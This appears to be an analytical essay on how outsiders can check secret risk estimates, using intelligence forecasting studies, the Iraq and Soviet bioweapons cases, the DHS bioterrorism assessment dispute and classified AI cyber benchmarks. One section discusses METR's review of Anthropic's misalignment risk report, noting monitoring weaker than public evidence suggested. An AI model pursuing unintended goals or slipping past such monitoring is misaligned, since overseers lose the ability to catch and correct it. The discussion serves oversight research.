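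About 20% of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly, and another group had no numbers. When Mandel and Barnes added each group back with cautious assumptions, the score rose only to 0.090 and 0.097. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found good accuracy and underconfidence.

But the study had no group without secret access, so it cannot show how much the secrets contributed. The analysts also had relevant degrees, colleagues who commented on drafts, and managers who challenged them, all of which could have improved their accuracy. Their 94% is also hard to compare with the result of the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm, which was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. The tournament's organisers chose its questions, while the Canadian analysts wrote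 their own forecasts, which may have been easier. One published example is that neither of two countries was likely to start a war within six months.

Careful review may explain much of the analysts' success, because national security staff do badly when they answer quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from NATO members and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. They were about as overconfident as members of the public who took the same survey. Although these were quick answers to general questions rather than assessments of classified evidence, the results are a reason not to assume that a national security career teaches people to judge probabilities. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence, and any cleared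 panel could make time for that.

### Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out why the agencies had been wrong. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), which drew on thousands of documents and interviews with hundreds of experts, found that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about these weapons (quoted by the Arms Control Association).

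The biological assessment rested mainly on one informant, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories and later proved to be a fabricator. In findings reproduced by OnTheIssues, the commission said that the Defense Department's human intelligence service never tried to validate his reporting. Doubts emerged well before the October 2002 estimate, but analysts resisted them because his story fitted what they already believed. The commission found no sign that the agencies had deliberately distorted the evidence.

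The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* reports that US contractors built a version of the laboratory Curveball described and found that "it works". The test showed at most that such a laboratory was possible. A risk model needs separate nodes for whether an attacker could do something and whether one is doing it. Secret technical work on the first question can create false confidence about the second.

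The nuclear assessment failed for a different reason. The CIA argued that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department correctly concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to this. Both sides had clearances, but the specialists knew more about centrifuges. On a panel that gave every agency an equal vote, the majority would have outvoted them.

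Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, examines the mobile laboratories in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), alongside Soviet anthrax work and two experiments in synthetic genomics. She argues that American assessments concentrate on equipment, materials and published methods, and neglect the people and organisations needed to make them work. To analysts with that focus, a plausible description of a laboratory looks like evidence of a weapon. They might have had doubts sooner if they had asked who would staff the laboratories, how those people had learned the work and whether their managers could hold a team together.

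Vogel found that commentators made a similar mistake about the public experiments, assuming that almost anyone could repeat a published result. She recommends that assessors combine technical data with social and political analysis. For a cleared panel, that means including people who have studied how laboratories work as well as people who know the secrets.

### The Soviet programme

American and British agencies made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, suspecting for years that it had a biological weapons programme but not grasping its size. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) reports that Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, was the first to alert Western intelligence to its extent when he defected to Britain in 1989. He described a network of secret laboratories that posed as a commercial organisation and employed several thousand people. In *Biohazard*, Ken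 Alibek, a deputy head of the organisation who defected in 1992, puts the number of sites at more than forty.

The claim that American agencies underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program needs some qualification. A declassified CIA memorandum shows that they did study Soviet efforts to make weapons with advanced biotechnology. An unknown number of other reports are still secret, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* points out, so outsiders cannot say exactly what the agencies believed or when.

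Pasechnik and Curveball were both secret human sources who gave inside accounts of biological weapons programmes. Pasechnik's account corrected Western estimates of the Soviet programme, but Curveball's misled analysts about Iraq's. The Soviet case supports giving a panel access to such sources, and the Iraqi case shows that the panel also needs to know how well the intelligence agency has checked them.

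People who work inside a programme may not know everything about it either. Even managers in the civilian part of the Soviet programme weren't cleared to know about high-level decisions, so a veteran may be reliable on laboratory work but only guessing about strategy. Governments also plant false secrets. In the late 1960s the United States ran a covert deception campaign to suggest it had a hidden biological weapons programme. The history of the Soviet programme calls this a horrendous mistake, because it may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans had never ended their programme.

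These two cases are famous because the agencies failed, so they show how analysts with access to secrets can go wrong, but not how often they do. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser object that critics often judge American intelligence by a handful of such cases, and that the agencies do not systematically score their estimates.

### From political forecasts to AI risk

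The forecasting studies are a fair guide to nodes about what attackers intend, but a poor one to nodes about technical obstacles. They mostly asked about events within about a year, such as ceasefires and elections. Newspapers cover these subjects closely, and leaders can change their minds after a spy has reported their plans. A technical obstacle stays in place for years, and perhaps only a closed programme has ever encountered it. Access to secrets should therefore help more with such an obstacle than it did in the tournament, unless AI has already removed it. There is less reason to expect an advantage on nodes about intentions, for which the tournament and the Iraqi failure are both closer comparisons.

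The studies also provide almost no evidence about very small probabilities. The Canadian scale had no value between 0% and 10%, and errors in this range barely affect the Brier score. Someone who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1% worsens their expected score by only 0.00008, but a risk model that used the estimate would be wrong by a factor of ten.

Corrections fitted to ordinary forecasts can be dangerous here. Mandel and Barnes reduced the Canadian analysts' underconfidence by replacing each forecast f with

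f^2.2 ÷ (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

Mandel and Barnes's correction cut the typical gap between forecasts and actual frequencies in their data from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They warn other agencies against copying it without studying their own forecasts first. A catastrophe model should not use it at all, because it would turn a forecast of 1% into about 0.004%, nearly 250 times lower.

None of this evidence shows that people with security clearances can judge what AI will add. *AI Forecasting*, a review of earlier predictions, found that even the specialist forecasters on the platform Hypermind had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in successive years. A weapons scientist's secret knowledge would not have corrected their forecasts.

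### Scoring a cleared panel

An agency can find out whether access to secrets helps by asking a panel questions to which the agency already knows the answers. Agencies have usually preferred expert reviews of past assessments, but *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) warns that people often draw the wrong lessons from reviews without scores. Outside government, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method that tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who score well.

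The questions should resemble the model's nodes. An official outside the panel could ask how many months a past programme took to finish a stage, what share of its attempts failed, how many plots of a certain kind the agencies recorded in a decade, or how often authorised test intrusions succeeded. The official should draw the questions at random from a long list, because an agency that chooses the questions may pick subjects that make its experts look good. Panellists should skip questions about any programme they worked on, because they may remember the answer instead of estimating it.

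The agency then needs to separate the effect of the secrets from the effect of the people.

| Group | What it reads before answering |
|---|---|
| Cleared experts, chosen at random | A classified file that bears on the question but does not contain the answer |
| The remaining cleared experts | An equally long file of public material |
| Open-literature experts | The same public material, with the question reworded so that it is unclassified |

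If cleared experts who read the classified file do better than cleared experts who read only public material, the secrets in the file helped. If the cleared experts who read only public material do better than the open-literature experts, the reason may be skill, training or secrets they learned years ago. The two cleared groups can swap files for the next set of questions, so that one unusually good forecaster does not decide the result. Mandel proposes comparing analysts with the prediction market in a similar way, by giving everyone the same questions and varying one possible cause at a time.

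Yes-or-no questions are an inefficient way to test whether access to secrets makes estimates more accurate. In the production example, knowing the secret improves the expected Brier score by 0.016, but chance shifts the difference in scores on a single question by about 0.1. An agency would need roughly 300 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even though the secret changes the probability fifteenfold.

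Asking for quantities works better. If a programme's records show that 2% of attempts succeeded and an expert says 10%, the agency learns from one question that the expert is wrong by a factor of five. It can average these factors on a logarithmic scale, so that an answer five times too high counts as much as one five times too low. The experts should also give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true answer. If the ranges contain it on 14 or fewer of 20 unrelated questions, the experts are almost certainly overconfident, because experts whose ranges were 90% reliable would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

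Before anyone answers, the agency should write down what result would count as success. For example, it could require that reading the classified file cut the typical error from a factor of five to a factor of three without making the ranges less reliable. Greater confidence after reading the file would not count, and neither would closer agreement with the agency's existing estimate, since Curveball's false reports produced both.

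Records of old programmes can test only estimates of the baseline without AI. To test judgements about uplift, the agency could run trials in which people attempt harmless laboratory or computing tasks with and without an AI system, and have the panel predict the results before seeing them. It should report the panel's scores separately for technical obstacles, numbers of attackers, attackers' intentions and uplift. If the classified files improve estimates of obstacles but not of intentions, the agency can leave intentions to an open panel and have its few cleared experts concentrate on obstacles.

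## Checking estimates that outsiders may not see

An agency that scores its own cleared panel can learn how accurate the panel is, but outsiders have to trust the result it reports. The US government has sometimes let outsiders check a secret risk estimate. The fullest example is a review of the bioterrorism risk assessment that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006, the department's first.

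### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In April 2004 a presidential directive told the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years and use the results to guide spending on biodefence. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to carry out the first assessment. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes it as a set of linked computer models covering 27 natural pathogens and one engineered one. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied probabilities for the events in an attack, such as the choice of target and the acquisition of the pathogen. Other models calculated the harm. The assessment ranked the 28 agents by risk, and DHS classified the report Secret.

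DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. Parnell chaired the committee, and his four coauthors on the article served on it. The committee's final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. The publisher's summary of the report lists mathematical and statistical mistakes that corrupted the results, unnecessarily complex probability models, and models far more detailed than the data could support.

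The committee's main objection was that the experts had given terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, as if they were earthquakes. But terrorists can see a new defence and choose another method. Suppose they have two methods, one causing $10 billion of harm and the other $8 billion, and experts think each equally likely. The expected harm per attack is $9 billion. A defence that cuts the first method's harm to $2 billion appears to reduce the expected harm by $4 billion, to $5 billion. If attackers always choose the more harmful method, the harm falls only from $10 billion to $8 billion, half the reduction the model predicts.

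DHS (2008) replied that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had agreed at a meeting in February 2007 that this was possible. DHS also objected that the committee's alternative models assumed attackers would know which choices caused the most harm, which even the US government could not always predict. Both points are reasonable, and the true saving in the example probably lies between $2 billion and $4 billion. But analysts who gave their estimates before a defence existed could not have allowed for attackers' reactions to it, so DHS would have to ask them again about each new defence.

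Parnell and colleagues also argued that multiplying many small probabilities makes a serious threat look negligible. They thought the method would have dismissed the risk of the September 11 attacks. This argument is weaker, because although any one detailed plot is unlikely, a model that adds up the probabilities of all the plots can still give a high total. The total will be too low if the experts' probabilities are too low or the model leaves out plots.

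Their criticism of the disease models is more convincing. The models needed input values that nobody had measured for any pathogen on the list, so the modellers had to make broad assumptions. The detailed results looked more precise than they were.

### The department's defence

DHS said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real and that the others came from misunderstandings. It said it had shown the committee that the real error did not affect the results, and that it had fixed the error for the 2008 assessment. Someone without a clearance can't rerun the secret calculation to find out who was right.

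DHS also said that a simpler method it had run alongside the main one confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. It complained that the committee had given this analysis only three sentences, although it took up 58 pages of the 2006 report.

How reassuring that agreement is depends on how DHS counted it. If the figure counts agents, the two methods agreed on about 21 or 22 of the 28. If it counts pairs of agents placed in the same order, the methods disagreed on between 75 and 95 of the 378 possible pairs, whereas two random rankings would disagree on about half. A useful summary would show whether the disagreements involved agents near the top of the list, where they could affect spending.

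Agreement between methods also does not rule out a mistake in inputs they share. If the same experts supplied figures for both, an obstacle those experts did not know about would distort both rankings. The comparison mainly tests whether the choice of method affects the results.

DHS also challenged the reviewers' independence, pointing out that the committee's chair had presented one of the recommended alternatives widely at conferences. The criticism may still be right, but a sponsor should choose some reviewers who have no competing method to promote. DHS asked two outside specialists, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to poll other experts and review the literature. They found that experts disagreed about whether to use probabilities for terrorists' decisions, which supports DHS's view that the committee had overstated its case. But DHS chose the specialists and set their question,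 so their review was not neutral.

The two sides also disagreed about what the committee should review. DHS said that it had asked only about the assessment's method, and that more than a third of the 13 recommendations concerned its scope. Parnell and colleagues thought the review should also cover whether the assessment was useful to policymakers. A sponsor can avoid this argument by stating beforehand whether reviewers may question a model's purpose and scope.

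### When the reviewers saw the report

The committee was much less critical at first. According to DHS, its interim report, published in early 2007, called the method adequate but incomplete. The committee explained that it had received the full 2006 report only after issuing the interim one, and that the additional information had changed its view.

DHS disputed this. Its security records showed that it had sent copies to Parnell, fellow committee member Gerald Brown, and the National Academies' headquarters on 16 October 2006. Parnell and Brown had also had time to read the report during a visit to the contractor on 3 October. DHS acknowledged that the interim report might already have been in production by then.

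Both accounts could be true, since two members may have had copies before the rest of the committee. An agency should therefore keep an unclassified log of which reviewers received which version, and when. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a favourable review is based on the full work or only on a briefing about it.

If the committee's explanation is right, the document had serious faults that the committee could not see from the briefings. If, as DHS says, the committee misunderstood the document, more discussion between modellers and reviewers might have prevented this. In either case, outsiders could learn little from an early endorsement based on summaries.

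### The first security check

The committee's final report also had to pass a security review before publication. Under DHS's procedure, the people who produced the original technical material made the first check, followed by security officials and senior managers. The people who wrote the assessment therefore decided first which parts of the committee's criticism might disclose secrets.

One practical reason for this procedure is that the authors know the material best and may notice a disclosure that a general security officer would miss. But they also have an incentive to call embarrassing passages sensitive. DHS received the draft in January 2008, and its staff prepared their rebuttal during the security review. The committee's harsh conclusions were published, so the check did not suppress the main findings, but outsiders cannot tell whether it removed useful supporting detail.

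A better procedure would separate security checks from accuracy checks. The authors could send factual corrections to the reviewers, who would decide whether to accept them. A classification specialist who had not worked on the model would have until a fixed date to decide what to remove, and would record a reason for each cut. If the reviewers thought a cut changed the meaning of their conclusions, they could appeal to someone outside the department.

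### What later assessments changed

DHS said it had carried out several of the interim report's recommendations in its 2008 assessment, and had planned and funded work for fiscal 2009 on models that treat attackers as decision-makers. Parnell and colleagues accepted that the 2008 version contained additions and refinements, but said none would change their view of the method.

Parnell and colleagues' verdict on the 2008 version deserves less weight than their verdict on the original, because the committee finished its deliberations before DHS released the new assessment and knew about the planned improvements from the department's briefings. They recommended a permanent panel of senior reviewers to advise the modellers and examine their results. Such a panel could have compared the two versions directly and told the public whether DHS had fixed each fault.

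### A classified benchmark for AI

The US government now faces similar questions about AI. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency led the work. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials.

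The order also called for a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order says that its section on the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered model. It adds that the system could miss risks if companies decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

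Classifying a benchmark for cyber capabilities makes some sense, because if the tasks were public, attackers could learn which weaknesses the NSA considers important, and developers could train their models on the tasks. But outsiders can't check whether classified tasks resemble real attacks or whether the threshold is set at the right level.

Even an appropriate benchmark can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. Suppose a test has 100 independent tasks, the threshold is 55%, and a model would succeed on half of all such tasks. The model has about an 18% chance of scoring 55% or more. If an outside assessor repeated the test with new tasks and the model had to pass both times to be designated, the chance of wrongly designating it would fall to about 3%. The second test would not show whether 55% was a good threshold, because that depends on how capability relates to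 harm.

The administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a group that campaigns for government transparency, argues that the order makes only the benchmark secret. It quotes an unnamed White House official as saying in August that officials need not publish something just because it is unclassified. The filing also summarises press reports that the framework covers closed models but not openly released ones, restricts company employees' access during the 30-day review, and does not clearly define the capabilities it covers.

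Protect Democracy requested the White House AI framework and related records on 7 August, and sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked for the framework's release. Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement on the request in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

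On 30 October the government said all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index officials supplied instead of the documents. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the partners approved for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were choosing partners about five weeks before the framework was final. This fits a June press report, cited in Protect Democracy's filing, that OpenAI was limiting its new models to partners the government had vetted.

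In early November, Bot Mutiny reported no court ruling on the government's reasons. A judge can read withheld records privately and decide whether the exemptions apply. That review would check whether the secrecy is lawful, but not whether the NSA's benchmark is any good.

### The reasons for secrecy

The government says disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. For the framework, it also relies on protections for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. It says the names of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports another defence, that the document is still changing.

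The case for withholding customer names is fairly strong, because hackers could target the organisations with early access. Withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August unless the government classified the framework later or the remark did not cover all of it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

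A document that is still changing can carry a date and version number. Publishing the procedure without the test questions would still let outsiders see who can challenge a decision, what happens when officials disagree, and whether anyone repeats a borderline test.

### Limits on the government's testing centre

In June the administration also restricted the main public source of government findings on AI capabilities, when the National Cyber Director instructed CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, describes this as a pause while agencies carried out the executive order. The Journal's sources expected internal testing to continue. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

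Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish its research where possible. He supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help other researchers.

The pause did not stop all of the centre's public reports. In July CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparing it with American and Chinese systems. On 23 July it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute of another Chinese model. But neither study shows that the centre may again publish full evaluations of new American models. The government has more reason to protect companies' secrets and its own early access when the models are American.

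The centre's position is also insecure. Its director, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that no law sets out the centre's responsibilities, so an administration can change them easily. The centre has since become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says it will lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Unclassified evaluations can still go unpublished, so outsiders may not see them.

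A modeller who uses the centre's published results should therefore check which AI models they cover. If the government publishes mainly on Chinese systems, which have been some months behind the best American ones, the public record will understate what the most capable models can do.

### Outside assessors for the NSA's benchmark

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluations, though government agencies would still make the final decision. It also proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish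 criteria for choosing trusted partners.

These centres already have secure buildings and staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI companies they would assess.

They are much less independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which sponsors all the centres the proposal names. A centre could probably tell the NSA that the agency had miscounted results or chosen unsuitable tasks, but it might hesitate to say that the whole programme was a mistake. The contract should protect the assessor's funding after an unfavourable review, and it should let the assessor send its conclusions to Congress's intelligence committees and publish an unclassified opinion.

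### METR and Anthropic's withheld evidence

AI companies have given some outside reviewers access to confidential evidence too. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

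Five days later METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. This danger differs from attackers misusing AI, but it raises the same problem of how to check a confidential risk judgement.

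METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. Less reassuringly, it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that one of those safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public evidence could have reached the same conclusion about current risk but trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake would matter more as models improved, because limited capabilities would no longer keep the risk low.

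METR could tell the public which way the withheld examples had moved its judgement without describing them. Risk modellers can use this kind of statement even when they can't use the evidence. For example, they could widen the range for a monitoring system's failure rate or raise its upper end, though they could not calculate how much to raise it.

METR also said it was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much its agreement should reassure anyone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader is 70% sure that the risk is low. If a reviewer would agree with the company 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, the reviewer's agreement raises the reader's confidence only to 79%. If the reviewer would agree only 10% of the time when the risk is high, its agreement raises that confidence to 96%. A reviewer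 should therefore report how likely its methods were to find a problem, as well as whether it found one.

Anthropic's right to redact a review of its own work resembles the authors' first check at DHS. The company knows best which details would help an attacker or a competitor, but it also benefits from a favourable report. Anthropic can make only narrow redactions and has no veto, which reduces this conflict of interest. METR's critical conclusions were published, which is some evidence that the terms give METR real freedom.

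METR works under different terms at OpenAI, which chose it as one of four embedded assessors in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's announcement, says that the assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime. Reviewers should therefore be free to disclose that a report exists and that the company has asked them to delay it.

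### What each kind of check would catch

| Check | Errors it could catch | Errors it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second cleared team | Slips in calculation and one panel's unusual judgements | A false source that both teams trust |
| Cleared academic reviewers | Unsuitable methods, statistical mistakes and false precision | Weak evidence whose origin they cannot trace |
| Published method with secret values | Missing steps, ignored links between nodes and attackers who never adapt | Wrong numbers |
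| Reviewer's public statement | A misleading choice of public evidence | Whatever the reviewer missed |
| Later declassification | False sources, political pressure and persistent overconfidence | Errors that affect decisions before the files open |

A second cleared team should make its own estimates before it sees the original ones, because reviewers who start from a finished model tend to stay close to its numbers. Suppose the original team gets 10% of the model's nodes badly wrong, half through its own mistakes and half because of false reports in the shared files. Comparing the two teams' estimates would expose nearly all of the first team's own mistakes, but both teams would have accepted the false reports. The share of nodes with undetected errors would therefore fall only to about 5%, and a third team using the same files would hardly lower it further.

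The second team should not be so different from the first that it brings the opposite bias. In 1976 the CIA gave a group of outside critics, known as Team B, access to classified intelligence on Soviet strategic forces. Officials had chosen people who already thought the agency underestimated the Soviet threat. Team B reached more alarming conclusions than the agency's, and several later proved exaggerated. Disagreement between teams shows which estimates need more work, but it doesn't settle which team is right.

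Cleared academics are better placed to notice that the whole method is wrong. The 2008 committee did this for DHS, and JASON, a standing group of cleared academic scientists in the United States, does similar work. In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how plutonium in nuclear warheads ages. The detailed report was classified, but the government released a summary, so the public learned that JASON had checked the research and that the plutonium in most warhead types would last at least a century. Academics are less useful for judging a secret informant, especially if the agency hides where a report came from. Their clearances also may not cover everything the modellers used.

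Outsiders can find many faults in a model without a clearance. For example, the 2006 assessment gave attackers' choices fixed probabilities, and anyone who knew this could have objected without seeing the values. An agency could publish its equations and program so that outsiders could run them with invented inputs. They could check that the total falls to zero when an essential step becomes impossible, that twice as many attempts produce twice the expected harm, and that a new defence makes attackers switch methods. These tests would also show whether the model handles links between nodes.

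If the agency published its method before the experts answered, it could correct the method while changes were still easy. Early publication would also make it harder for the agency to change the method later because it disliked the result. But where the model's structure is sensitive, the agency would have to publish a coarser version, and outsiders would be checking something simpler than the real model. Tiered disclosure can give cleared reviewers the rest.

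A public statement from a reviewer costs little once the review is finished, but a bare endorsement says almost nothing. A useful statement would cover:

- which files the reviewer read, and which requests the agency refused
- whether the secret evidence made the reviewer more or less confident than the public evidence did
- how large an error the review could have missed
- who made the redactions, and whether the reviewer thinks they changed the meaning

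Security officials would need to check these answers, because even a change in a reviewer's confidence about one narrow node can reveal something. A statement about the whole model, or a large group of nodes, is usually safer.

Declassification is the only one of these checks that lets everyone examine the evidence, the experts' reasons and the arguments inside the agency. Histories of the Iraqi and Soviet cases depend on it. It usually comes too late to correct an estimate of what current AI systems can do, but it can still show whether an agency's experts are regularly overconfident. People who expect outsiders to read their work one day may also keep better records. Agencies can declassify material faster when they have a reason to, as when the government declassified parts of the 2006 assessment in time for the 2008 review.

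When an agency finishes an estimate, it can publish a hash of the sealed model, its inputs and the experts' reasons, with a random string added to prevent outsiders from guessing the contents. When the agency later opens the files, anyone can use the hash to check that they haven't changed, though the original estimate could still have been bad.

For a model that affects large decisions, the agency should publish the method first and have cleared academics review it before the experts answer. Cleared specialists are scarce, so it can reserve the second team for the few nodes where an error would change the decision. If those nodes depend on a single informant or intercepted message, another team of modellers would add little, and the agency needs someone with authority to examine the source. Nobody properly examined Curveball as a source until it was too late.
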